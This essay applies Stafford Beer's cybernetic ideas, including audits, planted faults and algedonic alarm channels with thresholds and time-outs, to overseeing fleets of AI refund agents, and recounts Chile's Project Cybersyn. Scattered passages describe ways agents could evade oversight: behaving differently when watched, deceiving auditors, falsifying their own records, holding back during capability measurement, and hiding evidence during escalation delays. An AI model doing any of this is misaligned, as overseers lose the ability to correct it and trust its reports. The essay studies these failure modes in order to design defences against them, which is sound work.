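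The meaning of *L* is less clear for an AI agent. Overseers can delete the agent, remove its permissions or retrain its model, but these are penalties only if the agent acts as though it wants to avoid them. If it doesn't, *L* is zero, the threshold becomes g/g, or 1, and nothing less than auditing every decision would deter it. A worker agent created for a single task also won't be running for the 250 days over which audits might catch repeated cheating.

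Some agents may have aims beyond the task that deletion or retraining would interfere with. For them *L* is above zero, but the same aims give them a reason to deceive the auditor. If an agent can tell when someone is watching and behaves differently then, its effective audit probability is zero the rest of the time.

Audits of agents are therefore mainly useful for correcting them, and overseers should not count on deterrence. If 1,000 agents run on the same model and instructions, one correction can reach them all, whereas clerks learn from a colleague's dismissal only as much as they hear about it. But if overseers train the model only against the cheating that auditors detect, its remaining cheating may be the sort that auditors miss.

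The formula still applies to the people and companies involved. A company that supplies refund agents and has to repay ten times the value of every bad refund an auditor finds has an *L* in the ordinary sense. So does an engineer who could loosen an agent's instructions to improve the monthly figures.

### Testing the auditors

All the calculations so far assume that auditors notice the fault in every faulty decision they read. Overseers can test this by planting faults. Suppose they slip 20 faulty decisions into the pile the auditors will read, and the auditors catch 16. The auditors' detection rate is then around 80 per cent, and if they also reported four real faults, the pile probably contained about five real faults. With only 20 planted faults the estimate is rough, and a true rate anywhere between 56 and 94 per cent would fit the result.

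The planted faults have to go into the sample the auditors read. If overseers scattered the same 20 faults among the day's 200,000 decisions, the auditors would read an average of 0.04 planted faults, and the test would measure little except the sample size. Someone outside the audit team should keep a list of the planted faults, so that no customer receives a planted refund and no worker is blamed for one. The method's main weakness is that people can plant only faults they have thought of. Real faults that earlier audits missed and a customer later reported are better to plant than invented ones.

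Overseers can also have two auditors read the same records separately. Say that one finds 20 faults and the other 15, and that 10 of these are the same. The second auditor found 10 of the first one's 20, which suggests that the second auditor finds about half of all faults. If 15 is about half, the total is about 30:

20 × 15 / 10 = 30

The auditors together found 25 different faults out of an estimated total of about 30, so about five remain undetected. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking the fish in one catch and counting the marked ones in the next.

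The estimate depends on the two auditors being independent, meaning that the second is no more likely to find a fault the first found than one it missed. Two AI auditors built on the same model are unlikely to meet this condition, because they learned from the same examples and tend to notice and miss the same things. Suppose the records contain 60 faults, of which 30 are doctored photographs that this model always accepts as genuine. The auditors could still find 20 and 15 of the other 30, with 10 in common, and the formula would give 30. Shared habits can also increase the overlap. With 14 faults in common, the estimate falls to about 21, the number of different faults they have found, so the audit looks complete. If the refund workers also run on the same model, the auditors may accept a doctored photograph for the same reason the worker did.

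A person and a model would make a better pair, as would models from two developers, although even those may have been trained on much of the same text. Overseers can test any pair by planting faults in the records. If they plant 40 and each auditor misses 10, two independent auditors would both miss only two or three of the same faults on average. If they both miss the same nine, the second auditor catches only one fault that the first missed, and the records probably contain more undetected faults than the formula estimates.

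## Designing the alarm channel

In the running example, a random audit has only a 0.2 per cent chance of checking any particular decision, and the check comes after the worker has made it. Beer's alarm channel gives overseers another way to learn of a serious fault, while it is still happening. Its designer has to choose what to measure, how far a measurement may stray, how long the unit has to correct a deviation, who is told next, and what they must then do.

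### The algedonode

The word algedonic combines the Greek *algos* (pain) and *hedos* (pleasure), and Beer explained it with the example of a dog trainer. The trainer does not know how the dog's brain works and the dog does not understand English, but the trainer can still change the dog's behavior by rebuking or rewarding it.

In *Brain*, Beer described the algedonode, a small machine that learns in this way. A roulette wheel stands for the outside world, and each spin sends a current to one of ten contacts. At first, five contacts rest on a brass strip that lights a red bulb and five on a strip that lights a green one. An operator who likes red presses a switch marked "Reward" when the red bulb lights and one marked "Punish" when the green bulb lights. The operator does not know that both switches have the same effect. Each moves the strips one notch, so that one more contact rests on the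 red strip. After one press the chance of red is 60 per cent, and after two it is 70.

The push could also vary in strength. A slight mistake might move the odds from 50:50 to 51:49, and a dangerous one to 99:1. Beer did not want the odds to reach 100:0. In the version he built, one contact always lit the red bulb and another always lit the green, so even a fully trained machine showed the wrong colour one time in ten. If the operator came to prefer green, there would still be an occasional green light to reward. He thought managers wasted their organisation's errors by only correcting them, when an error might show that the rules needed to change.

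He also designed a hierarchy of 32 algedonodes in four rows, which chose among 16 bulbs. One full correction to a single column raised the chance of its red bulb from 6 to 23 per cent, because the correction also shifted the choices in the rows above, without requiring any explanation of what had gone wrong.

In these machines, pain and pleasure come down from someone who judges the result, whereas in the alarm channel they go up from the work to the people responsible for it. The signal is equally crude in both directions, which makes it useful between levels that describe the work in different terms. The people at the top think about money and customers rather than the order numbers and photographs that fill a refund worker's records, but they can understand that something is bad and getting worse without reading those records.

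### Three ratios

An automatic alarm has to monitor a number. Beer based this number on three levels of achievement rather than on money, because a cost report shows what a unit spends now but not the damage a manager may be doing to its future. Actuality is what the unit is doing now. Capability is what it could do now, with the same resources and constraints, if it really worked at it. Potentiality is what it ought to be doing once it has developed its resources and removed constraints, within what people already know to be feasible.

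He then divided these by one another:

- productivity = actuality / capability
- latency = capability / potentiality
- performance = actuality / potentiality = productivity × latency

(Latency here has nothing to do with delay. It shows how much of its potential a unit is equipped to reach.)

Suppose a refund worker decides 200 cases a day. It could decide 250 with its present tools, and 400 with a faster way of opening photographs, which the company knows how to build. Then an engineer moves it to a cheaper model that can decide at most 200 cases a day and actually decides 190.

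| | Actuality | Capability | Potentiality | Productivity | Latency | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 200 | 250 | 400 | 0.800 | 0.625 | 0.500 |
| After the change | 190 | 200 | 400 | 0.950 | 0.500 | 0.475 |

Productivity has risen but the other two ratios have fallen, so an overseer who watched only productivity would congratulate the engineer. Beer had in mind managers who earned marvellous reputations by cutting budgets and letting valuable people go. He thought they were doing more than anyone else to wreck industry.

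When less is better, the fractions are inverted. If a case costs 20p now, could cost 16p and ought to cost 10p, productivity is 16/20, or 0.8 again. These ratios let overseers compare speed with cost, and one unit with a very different one.

People will argue about the figures for capability and potentiality. Beer accepted that these were somewhat arbitrary, but thought this did little harm as long as nobody could change them arbitrarily later, because the useful information is in how the ratios change. A worse problem for the refund agents is that a count of decisions doesn't measure their quality, so overseers need other indicators, such as the share of refunds that customers dispute.

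### The filter

If every change in every ratio set off an alarm, the interruptions would keep people from their work. The statistical filter Beer designed for routine reports prevents this by suppressing readings within the range of ordinary variation.

A common way to set the limits is to use the standard deviation, or sigma, which measures how far readings typically fall from their average. Suppose a worker's productivity averages 0.80 with a sigma of 0.03. Three-sigma limits are then 0.71 and 0.89, or about 178 and 222 decisions a day. The filter suppresses a reading of 0.76 and passes on one of 0.68.

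The usual probability tables apply to readings that spread evenly on both sides of the average. A ratio that can never exceed 1 tends to have a longer tail on one side, so Beer stretched the scale with a trigonometric formula before using the tables. The software his team later commissioned for Chile also forecast where a series was heading. A filter that keeps updating its baseline from recent readings may miss a slow decline, because the baseline falls along with the readings.

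### The time-out

When a reading passes the filter, the alarm goes first to the unit itself. If the unit brings the indicator back to normal within an agreed time, nobody above it needs to know. If it doesn't, the alarm goes to the next level up, which gets its own time limit. Beer made this step automatic because a unit might be "too cocksure, or too lazy, or too corrupt" to report its own trouble. An alarm that reached a government minister would be a disgrace, since every level below would have failed.

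Beer saw that such a system could become oppressive, so he wanted the people in each unit to help set and agree to the recovery time for each indicator. He believed they would accept automatic reporting of their difficulties if they controlled its terms. An AI agent's agreement is less reliable, because the agent may accept a recovery time it cannot meet. Overseers can instead base the recovery time on how long past repairs took.

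A time-out should be longer than a normal repair and shorter than the time in which the damage becomes unacceptable. Each refund worker can pay out at most £4,000 a day, so a company may be willing to give one faulty worker a day to recover. But a bad change to their shared instructions could make all 1,000 workers pay every request, at up to £4 million a day, or about £167,000 an hour. If a normal repair takes longer than the company can tolerate the losses, no time-out meets both limits, and the payments should stop automatically while someone investigates. When an alarm passes through several levels, their time-outs add up.

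Overseers also have to define recovery. If a fault lowers a worker's average productivity by three sigma, to exactly the lower limit, half of the worker's later readings will still fall inside the limits by chance. If a single normal reading cancels the alarm, there is a 50 per cent chance that the next reading will cancel it despite the fault. If the rule requires three normal readings in a row, the chance that the next three will cancel it is 12.5 per cent.

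### Alarms raised on judgement

An alarm based on measurements can respond only to indicators somebody chose in advance. Tom Graves, in *Pervasives and the VSM algedonic link* (2015), imagines a ship where only the most junior crew member has noticed a danger. The warning has to get as fast as possible to whoever can act on it, without climbing through the ranks. Beer also expected people in the units to appeal directly to those at the top, though their appeals would have to get past a secretariat.

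A measured alarm works even when the unit wants to hide a problem, but it misses any problem that does not move an indicator. A person or agent may notice such a problem, but has to be willing to report it. An alarm raised on judgement should have no time-out, because whoever raises it may believe that the unit cannot or will not correct the fault.

To give agents this ability, overseers can provide a tool that sends a short message to a person without going through the supervisor agent. If each of the 1,000 workers used it once a month, people would get about 33 messages a day, which would use a sixth of the 200 readings a day reserved for audits. The messages will not arrive evenly. One strange letter template could make hundreds of workers raise the same alarm on the same morning, so it helps to group similar messages and read a few from each group. Graves also thought such signals may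 need to travel sideways. For example, a worker that discovers a forged courier receipt should warn the other workers as well as the people above.

### What pleasure signals are for

Good news can also be worth an alarm. If one worker settles disputes twice as fast as the rest because it asks for a second photograph, overseers will want the others to do the same. An alarm can also be useful when a unit regularly exceeds its stated capability, because that means the estimate is too low.

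Unexplained success can also be a sign of cheating. The refund workers that stop checking photographs might decide 240 cases a day instead of 200. Their productivity would rise to 0.96, well above the upper limit of 0.89. An overseer who had set only a lower limit would get no alarm. A pleasure signal should therefore lead to a few audits before anyone copies the method.

### Writing down the choices

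Here is an invented set of alarms for the refund agents.

| What sets it off | Time-out | Who hears next | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker's productivity leaves its three-sigma limits | 200 decisions | Supervisor agent | Read ten of the worker's records, then correct the fault or pass the alarm on |
| The courier's records contradict a worker's unusually often | 100 decisions | Supervisor agent | Stop the worker's refunds and look for the cause |
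| Ten or more workers leave their limits on the same indicator in one day | None | Person on duty | Undo the latest change to shared instructions, then look for the cause |
| A worker tries to change a customer's bank details | None | Person on duty | Withdraw the worker's permissions, then investigate |
| An agent raises an alarm on judgement | None | Person on duty | Read it within an hour and reply |

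People often leave out the last column. An alarm is of little use if the person on duty has no authority to undo a change or withdraw a permission. Overseers should also decide what happens if nobody answers. For example, all refunds above £150 could stop after an hour.

After the fault has ended, the recipient should follow Beer's advice about errors and ask whether the policy or the indicator needs to change.

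The units should not set their own thresholds. Beer compared a manager to a nerve cell, which fires only when its combined inputs exceed a threshold. Cells that fired at every stray impulse would drive a person mad. He had the level above judge whether a threshold suited the conditions, and he preferred to change thresholds slowly.

### How many false alarms to expect

Suppose overseers track ten indicators for each of the 1,000 workers and take one reading of each a day. That gives them 10,000 series. If the readings follow the bell-shaped normal distribution and nothing is wrong, 0.27 per cent of them will fall outside three-sigma limits by chance:

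10,000 × 0.0027 = 27 false alarms a day

About half of these will be pleasure signals. Now suppose that the workers, the supervisors and the leads each clear 90 per cent of the false alarms they receive, so that one in ten moves up at each level. The number that reaches a person is

27 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.027 a day

or one every 37 days. The agents are not busy either. Each worker has a false alarm about every 37 days, and so does each supervisor and each lead, because each of them has ten agents below it and receives one in ten of their alarms. If the agents cleared only 80 per cent, the load on each recipient would double at every level, and people would have a false alarm every four or five days.

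The threshold makes a large difference. The last column in this table assumes a fault that moves one indicator's average by three sigma.

| Threshold | False alarms a day | False alarms that reach a person | Average time until the fault sets off an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sigma | 455 | One every 2 days | 1.2 days |
| Three sigma | 27 | One every 37 days | 2 days |
| Four sigma | 0.6 | One every 4 years | 6 days |

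Overseers can use the same arithmetic to recognise a shared fault. On any one indicator, the 1,000 workers produce an average of 2.7 false alarms a day. If these are independent, ten or more will occur on the same day only about once in 2,000 days. When that many do occur, the workers probably share a problem, which is why this signal goes straight to a person in the table of alarms.

### Clearing a real emergency by mistake

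The agents that clear false alarms can also clear real ones. If each of the three levels wrongly clears one real emergency in ten, 73 per cent of real emergencies (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) reach a person. If the agents cannot tell real alarms from false ones and each level clears 90 per cent of the alarms it receives, only one real emergency in 1,000 reaches a person.

These figures assume that the levels make their mistakes independently. If they all run on the same model, they may all misjudge the same cases. The channel then loses fewer emergencies, perhaps as few as 10 per cent, because the supervisors and leads wrongly clear only the kinds of emergency that the workers have already cleared. But people will never hear about those kinds, however often they happen.

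Beer thought some loss of this sort was natural. He described System Three as wide awake to what happens below it but sleepy about telling anyone above. In the body, similar inhibition keeps minor signals, such as those from the big toe, from overwhelming the higher brain. In organisations, he had seen it cut managing directors and prime ministers off from what was going on. The brain solves this problem with a separate arousal system, which copies incoming signals and sends them up by several routes with different filters.

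Overseers can copy this arrangement with little effort. In the example, the agents clear about 27 false alarms a day. Workers clear 24 of these, and supervisors and leads clear the other three. Looking briefly at all 27 would take up about 7 per cent of the 400 readings people do each day. They could not investigate every one in depth, but they might notice if the agents kept dismissing the same thing.

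A second route helps less if it misses the same problems as the first. Beer calculated that if a message has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong, and subordinates send it three times, the chance that all three versions are wrong is 2.7 per cent. He got this figure by cubing 0.3, which is correct only if the errors are independent.

### How an alarm channel goes wrong

Alarm fatigue begins when most alarms are false. Suppose the refund agents have ten real emergencies a year. At the bottom level, these are mixed in with nearly 10,000 false alarms, so someone who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right about 99.9 per cent of the time. At the top, if 73 per cent of the emergencies get through, people receive about seven real alarms and ten false ones a year, so they have good reason to take each one seriously.

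An AI agent can learn the same habit without getting tired, if it is trained on records in which almost every alarm was harmless. In both people and agents, the signs are alarms cleared within seconds or without opening the records, and the same explanation pasted into one case after another.

Managers who are tired of alarms may raise the threshold. Moving it from three sigma to four almost eliminates false alarms and makes the daily figures look much better, but it also triples the average time until the fault in the earlier table sets off an alarm. Overseers should be suspicious if thresholds go up after busy weeks, or if alarms become less frequent while auditors keep finding as many faults as before. Logging every threshold change and the reason for it makes this easier to spot.

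Some organizations punish whoever raised the alarm. The algedonode illustrates the effect. Suppose the red bulb is the alarm, and the operator presses "Punish" every time it lights and "Reward" every time the green bulb does. After four presses, nine of the machine's ten contacts light the green bulb whatever the wheel does, including one that is permanently green. The remaining contact still lights the red bulb at random, so the machine looks healthy nine times out of ten and its alarms have nothing to do with events.

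A company can suppress alarms unintentionally by scoring its supervisor agents on how few they escalate, then training or selecting them by that score. It would be better to score them on whether they escalated the right ones. In human teams, the warning sign is that customers or auditors discover problems the staff had known about for weeks.

Silence is hard to interpret because it may mean that everything is fine or that the channel has stopped working. The expected number of false alarms helps distinguish the two. A team of ten workers has 100 series, so at three sigma it should produce about eight false alarms in 30 days. If the readings are independent, the chance of none is about one in 3,300. A team that has raised no alarms for a month has probably either stopped sending its measurements or had its limits widened. To notice this, people need a count of the alarms raised at the lowest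 level, including those the agents cleared.

### Test signals and drills

A test signal checks that the path works. Each worker's measuring program can send a harmless signal every hour, and a missing signal counts as an alarm. Beer sketched something similar for signals in the other direction, imagining a higher level with twenty lines to a unit. About fifteen would show mild approval as long as things were normal, and all twenty might go dead when events got out of control. A cut wire then looks like an emergency and somebody checks it, whereas on a line that carries a signal only when there is trouble, it would look like normal operation.

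A drill also checks the judgement of everyone along the alarm's path. Somebody outside the hierarchy feeds in the measurements of a realistic emergency without telling the agents or the person on duty. This organiser records how far the alarm gets, how long it takes and what the recipient does. As with planted faults, real past cases work best, and the organiser has to stop any consequences, such as frozen refunds, from taking effect.

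It takes many drills to show that a channel is reliable. After 20 successful drills in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent (with 95 per cent confidence), and after 60 it could still be as high as 5 per cent. At one drill a week, 60 drills take 14 months, and they would outnumber the real and false alarms that reach people. Overseers can learn faster by testing the levels separately. They might give each of the 100 supervisors one drill a month and stop the alarm as soon as the supervisor passes it up, which would give them 1,200 results a year without disturbing anyone at the top.

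### Figures that the unit produces itself

The alarm channel depends on measurements that somebody may corrupt. Beer argued that "garbage in, garbage out" does not hold for a program that learns, because such a program can test its inputs against one another. If one input does not agree with anything else, the program gives it nine-tenths of its normal weight and checks whether the results improve. If they do, it tries eight-tenths, and so on until it ignores that input. Beer added that the people in charge might well believe the discarded input is terribly important.

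Ignoring an input that correlates with nothing makes sense for a broken instrument, such as a thermometer that gives random readings, but it is dangerous for alarms. A smoke detector that has been silent for ten years also correlates with nothing, and a program that learned from those years might decide it was useless. Overseers should keep the weights of the inputs they rely on in an emergency fixed unless an inspection finds an input faulty.

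The method is weaker still when a unit produces its own figures. Suppose a refund worker has ten indicators. Nine come from records the worker writes, and the tenth is a count of complaints that customers send directly to the company. If the worker falsifies its records consistently, the nine will match one another and the complaint count will look like an outlier. Beer's program would then start to give less weight to the only input the worker hasn't falsified. The program should restore that weight if results get worse, provided somebody measures them independently. If the worker reports the results too, the program may register an improvement in control.

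Beer reported a small case of manipulation. He had proposed a dial that people could turn to show how satisfied they were, without explaining why. His son Simon, an electronic engineer, built ten of these dials and linked them to a meter that showed the total. In a trial in Chile, about fifteen friends used them to respond to a lecture. They soon learned to rig the result, and plotted to confuse the lecturer by switching between approval and disapproval. No program could have caught them by comparing inputs, because nobody else had a record of what they felt.

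A unit can also manipulate its measured capability. An agent that holds back while overseers measure its capability will get a low figure, and so will look productive afterwards. Comparing it with other workers does not help if they all hold back in the same way, as copies of one model might.

When units write their own records, overseers should therefore base at least some indicators on the same outside evidence that auditors use. They can then use the rate of disagreement between the records and that evidence as another indicator. If workers' records usually contradict the courier's in 2 per cent of cases but one worker's do so in 9 per cent, the difference justifies an alarm even before anyone knows which record is wrong. A program outside the worker's control should calculate the figures. When auditors reconstruct a case, they can also recalculate that worker's indicators for the day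 from the original evidence and compare them with the figures sent through the alarm channel.

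## What happened when Chile built the alarm system

Project Cybersyn was Beer's largest attempt to build an alarm channel, and the trial in which a lecturer's friends rigged the satisfaction dials was a sideline of it. From November 1971 to September 1973, Beer and a Chilean team worked to connect the country's nationalised factories to a computer in Santiago. The computer would warn a factory of trouble and inform higher levels only if the trouble lasted. Beer described the project in the second edition of *Brain*, warning that he was no historian and could write about it only in the first person. The historian Eden Medina later interviewed participants and read the project's letters and reports. Her article *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (2006) and her book *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011) largely agree with Beer about the design, but describe a system that worked differently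 in practice.

### The brief

Salvador Allende, a Marxist, became president of Chile in 1970, leading a coalition. By the end of 1971, his government had taken over the major mines and 68 other private companies. It sent managers called interventors to run the nationalised firms. According to Medina, the coalition parties shared out these jobs equally. Many interventors were competent, but some were unqualified or corrupt, and workers sometimes refused to listen to one from a rival party. National economic statistics took about six months to collect.

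In July 1971, Fernando Flores wrote to Beer for help. Flores was a senior manager at CORFO, the state development agency in charge of nationalisation, and knew Beer's books. Beer arrived in November and agreed a plan with Flores's team in eight days. He then explained the Viable System Model to Allende, who had trained as a pathologist and easily followed the comparison with the nervous system. Allende wanted a system that decentralised decisions, gave workers a part in management and reduced bureaucracy. When Beer drew System Five, which he had reserved for the president, Allende leaned back and said, "At last, el pueblo" (the people).

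### How it was supposed to work

The project could get time on only one mainframe computer. The team linked the factories to it by telex, a network of machines that exchange typed messages, and used microwave links that Chile already had for tracking satellites. Some managers agreed to take part because they would get a free telex machine.

Engineers visited the factories and drew flow charts in which the thickness of a line showed how much material moved along it. The charts helped them choose what to measure, such as stocks of raw materials and finished goods, and any process that might become a bottleneck. They also measured the share of employees absent, which Beer took as a rough sign of morale. He wrote that ten or a dozen indices were enough for a plant, while Medina puts the number of critical variables at about five. Each factory would send its figures once a day, and the computer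 would turn them into Beer's three ratios. A factory could also add its own index without saying what the index measured, and the computer would monitor that too.

Cyberstride was the program that looked for significant changes. Beer commissioned it from consultants in London, who soon replaced their first method with a newly published forecasting technique that used probability to distinguish kinds of change. If a cement kiln's productivity fell from 0.80 to 0.70 for a day and then recovered, the program should treat the reading as a passing error. If productivity stayed at 0.70, that was a step change, and if it fell by 0.01 every day, that was a trend. Once the program detected a change, it became more sensitive, because the next few readings would matter more than usual.

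Under Beer's time-out rule, a warning was to go first to the plant. If the fault was not corrected, the warning would go to the enterprise that owned the plant, then to the committee for that sector of industry, then to a larger branch, and finally to the minister. Normally each level saw only figures that described its own work, since a minister of economics has no use for the daily output of a limestone crusher. An alarm, however, sent the plant's own index to the levels above.

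### Who set the time-out and who heard first

Beer expected the engineers to set each time-out with the help and agreement of the workers' committees. Medina found that the engineers set the time-outs, and often condescended to workers or dealt only with management. Beer admitted that his teams did not always consult people in the spirit he intended. Most workers never knew the system existed.

The plants also did not get their intended chance to correct a fault before CORFO knew about it. Isaquino Benadof, who managed the Cyberstride work in Santiago, told Medina that his office received the factories' figures every afternoon, ran them through the computer and sent the results to CORFO without notifying the interventors. Her book, which the statistician Cosma Shalizi quotes in his notes, *Project Cybersyn* (2022), gives a slightly different account, in which the staff alerted the enterprise,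 CORFO's telex room and the project's director, Raúl Espejo, "all at the same time".

The plant's freedom depended on people in Santiago keeping a warning to themselves. Medina suggests that someone may have been able to remove this safeguard just by walking down the hall from the telex room. Beer would have preferred small computers in every factory, which could have warned the managers there before anyone else, but Chile could not afford them.

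A modern designer can make the delay harder to bypass by having a separate program warn the unit at once, log the warning, and release it to the next level only when the time-out ends. The delay also gives a dishonest AI agent time to hide evidence, so auditors should be able to read the log at any time.

### How much was running

| Part | Purpose | State by September 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybernet | Telex network between factories and government | In regular use |
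| Cyberstride | Detecting changes and raising alarms | Working, but slow |
| Checo | Simulating the economy to test policies | Experimental |
| Operations room | A place to read alarms and decide what to do | Prototype complete, never in operational use |

Beer and Medina differ widely on how many enterprises took part. Beer wrote that the system included about 60 per cent of the enterprises in the nationalised economy by October 1972, but elsewhere in the book he put it at some 70 per cent of that economy, or about 400 enterprises. The latest count in Medina's article comes from a May 1973 speech by Allende, when 26.7 per cent of the nationalised industries, or more than 100, belonged to the system to some degree. Beer may have been counting every enterprise with a telex link, since he conceded that many of the indices were not yet calibrated. Fewer plants probably had working alarms than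 any of these figures suggests.

Calibration was slow at first. In May 1972, the team needed a week to adjust the program for eight series of readings. At that rate, ten indices for each of 100 plants would have taken 125 weeks. The team later wrote programs to speed this up, but in July Cyberstride was still handling only 30 indices, about enough for three plants.

The data also arrived more slowly than Beer had hoped. He wrote of real-time control in his early reports, but a factory could send figures only once a day, and the staff were frustrated at having to keep reminding managers to send them. The first computer they used sometimes took more than 48 hours to process the figures, so they moved to a less busy one. From late 1972, CORFO used the network to collect figures for a daily report, hand-delivered to the presidential palace. The figures were several days old by then, but that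 was far better than waiting six months. Shalizi concludes that Cyberstride failed at its task of catching problems early because its warnings came too late. Late warnings also gave busy managers little reason to send their figures on time.

Few managers seem to have wanted more than better tools for their old way of working. Tomás Kohn, who modelled textile factories for the project, told Beer in April 1973 that he had met no manager who was really motivated by the central idea. The interventor at MADEMSA, a maker of electrical appliances, was more enthusiastic and said the figures motivated his employees. He also directed the national computing centre, and the factory stopped work on Cybersyn when he left.

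The operations room became the most famous part of the project. Seven chairs stood in a circle, with large buttons in the arms for calling up charts on the surrounding screens. The charts were slides that designers drew by hand. The room was ready for experiments on 10 January 1973, but Beer wrote that of course it was not running the Chilean economy.

### The October 1972 strike

The network's main success came in a crisis it wasn't designed for. In October 1972, truck owners, shopkeepers and other opponents of the government tried to shut down the economy. Flores set up an emergency centre at the presidential palace, with further centres for transport, energy, food and other needs. Telex machines, many of them installed for Cybersyn, connected these centres with the rest of the country.

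About 2,000 messages a day came in, or one every 43 seconds. By Beer's account, the staff divided the work among eight desks, which would leave each with a message about every six minutes. Two senior members of the team organised a filter to separate alarms that needed an instant decision from the rest, which helped to build a picture of the situation.

According to Medina's book, a factory running out of fuel could report it over the network, and the industrial centre would pass the message to enterprises that could help. If raw materials were waiting in the port of Valparaíso, someone could find a truck and a road that was still open. Gustavo Silva, who was in charge of energy at CORFO, credited the network with coordinating 200 loyal trucks while 40,000 drivers were on strike. He also valued the written record, which a telephone call would not have left, because it let people see why things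 had happened and correct their mistakes.

Beer reported that an unnamed minister thought the government would have fallen on the night of 17 October without these tools. Medina considers the network's role significant but less decisive. The strike ended after Allende brought three senior officers into his cabinet, so the network may have given him time to make that deal. Shalizi argues that the government used neither Cyberstride nor any cybernetic principle, and that telegrams would have worked as well. He is right that the automatic alarms played no part. But sorting 2,000 messages by urgency, and passing news of one factory's shortage to another that could relieve it, is close to what Beer wanted from alarms and from System Two.

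The alarms that worked in October were the ones people raised on their own judgement. A manager who needed fuel could say so even if no engineer had thought to measure fuel, and someone at the other end had the authority to act. Managers also had an incentive to report this kind of trouble, because they would get help. The strike therefore provides little evidence about whether they would have used the network to report news that made them look bad.

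### The missing audit

None of Cybersyn's four parts was a sporadic audit. The engineers who drew the flow charts studied the work closely, but they did so to decide what to measure, not to check whether the figures later reported were true.

In a diagram from late 1972, Beer placed the government's agency for fair trading and price control on the line representing the audit channel. He wrote that the team had seen a year earlier that the agency was suitable but had not acted on this, because their model had combined two levels of the economy into one. The agency already had its own duties, and Beer did not describe it checking the figures that factories sent to Cyberstride.

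Shalizi noticed that Medina's book doesn't discuss whether the factories reported honestly. Managers could have hidden problems, exaggerated them to get help, or understated their plants' capacity so that they would get easier targets. Shalizi thought such misreporting would have mattered if Cybersyn had become important. Honest reporting already mattered at MADEMSA, where employees used the figures as a basis for bonuses.

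Without an audit, nobody was in a good position to find out whether the factories cheated or whether alarms fail without audits. When the computer reported that a plant was normal, the staff in Santiago couldn't tell whether it was running well or someone had sent in a false figure. For the same reason, the lack of reports of false figures is only weak evidence that the figures were accurate.

To prevent dishonesty after a series of scandals, Allende ordered that every decision on international trade go through one official with a spotless reputation. But the official was often abroad, conducting negotiations of his own. In May 1973 Beer left for Europe without the letters of authorisation he needed to arrange sales of Chilean wine, fish and minerals. Inspecting a random selection of deals might have discouraged corruption without delaying every honest one.

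### Asking citizens directly

In March 1972, Beer proposed a national alarm channel, which he called the People's Project or Cyberfolk. Television let the government speak to everyone daily, while citizens could answer only at elections or through a slow bureaucracy. Beer thought pressure would build until it led to unrest.

Beer rejected opinion polls because whoever writes the questions decides what people can say, and people may lie if they fear being identified. He proposed that people watch a political broadcast together and turn a dial anywhere between total disquiet and total satisfaction. The system would add up their settings and show the total on a studio meter visible to both speakers and viewers. Medina describes a plan to put such dials in a representative sample of homes.

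The project never got beyond the ten dials used in the lecture. Social scientists began to study how people might use them, and Beer planned a factory trial in which each section would have a dial and the boss would see the total. The government fell before the trial took place.

A total can also hide a serious conflict. If half the viewers are completely satisfied and half are in despair, the meter gives the same reading as if everyone were lukewarm, and Chile in 1972 was bitterly divided. Beer worried more about timing, since the public may take a long time to recognise what a policy will lead to. When the British politician Richard Crossman left office, he told Beer that he had been blamed for his predecessor's foolish decisions and that his successor would get the credit for his wise ones.

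### The charge of Big Brother

Beer planned to announce Cybersyn in a lecture in England in February 1973, while the government announced it in Santiago. A London newsletter got hold of the story first, and on 7 January the *Observer* ran an article headlined "Chile run by computer". Beer urged the government to hold a full press presentation at once and to show the operations room on television. Others feared this would invite sabotage. The government made and reversed decisions daily for a week, then did nothing. Beer later called the leak an alarm his colleagues had ignored. They had built a channel for alarms about production, but nobody was responsible for receiving any other kind.

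The Chilean magazine *Ercilla* then wrote of Mr Beer's "big brother", and the right-wing *Qué Pasa* told its readers that the government was controlling them by computer. Two British magazines said the system was too centralised and abused the Chilean people. Herb Grosch, an American computing expert, wrote to one of them that the whole idea was "beastly". He refused to believe that the team could have built such a system in a few months, and was glad that it was only a bad dream.

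Beer answered that the design protected autonomy. Each level directly received reports only about its own work, and faults that a plant corrected in time would not be reported to higher levels. The computer was in Santiago because Chile could not pay for others, and he wanted workers' committees to take over the tools. But in April 1973, he warned that if people took the invention apart and used its tools separately, the tools could become "instruments of oppression". By then, the repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa had shown an interest in building similar systems. Some Chilean opposition parties had also written to congratulate him on the design, except for its emphasis on worker participation.

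In her book, Medina calls such criticisms partly ill-informed, because Beer used "control" to mean a system's ability to regulate itself, not domination from above. There is little evidence that the computer watched citizens. The factories sent figures for stocks, output and total attendance, and the system was too slow and incomplete to control anybody closely. The charge of centralisation has more support. All the figures went to one place, the centre learned of faults at least as early as the plants, and most workers had no say. In her article, Medina concludes that the new tools tended to reinforce the management practices that had left workers without power before Allende. The main protection against interference from above was a rule about who should be told of a fault first, and the staff did not follow it.

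### What the coup left unknown

In April 1973, Beer judged the project against four aims. He thought the team had met its technical objectives and might yet get managers to use the results. It was unclear whether the project had helped the people, and he no longer expected a new system of government.

On 8 September, Allende ordered the team to move the operations room into the presidential palace. Three days later the armed forces overthrew the government, and Allende died in the palace. Officers tried to understand Cybersyn, failed, and dismantled the room.

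The finished version of Cyberstride had produced its first printout in November 1972, so it had run for ten months at most. That is too short to tell whether managers would have grown tired of alarms or learned to shape their figures, or whether CORFO would have used its early knowledge to interfere. Soaring inflation, shortages and strikes during those months would also have masked any effect on production. Comparing connected industries with the rest would not isolate the system's effect either, because the connected ones were about a quarter of the total but earned half the revenue, making them nearly three times as large on average.

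Shalizi guesses that if the government had survived, Cybersyn would have become an early management dashboard, with charts of performance and alerts when something changed. He thinks such a tool could be useful, but that its politics would depend on who could see the figures and who had the power to act on them.

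## Repeating the two channels through many layers

Beer planned for Cybersyn's alarms to pass up through five levels, from the plant to the minister, but a single office in Santiago did the measuring for all five levels. Under his theory, each level should have had its own management, audits and alarms.

In the seminar, Beer traced the repeated structure from the army down through regiments, battalions and platoons to sections of soldiers. He worked on two adjacent levels at a time.

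The running example has 111 managers: the human team, 10 leads and 100 supervisors. Each has ten units below it. A supervisor therefore needs a queue that stops two workers taking the same case, the right to read any worker's full record unannounced, and alarm limits for its team. It also needs a way to learn of new kinds of fraud, and a version of the company's policy that fits its cases. Overseers can copy one design 111 times and change only the limits. Beer credited this kind of repetition for his speed in Chile, but overseers would also copy any mistake in the design 111 times.

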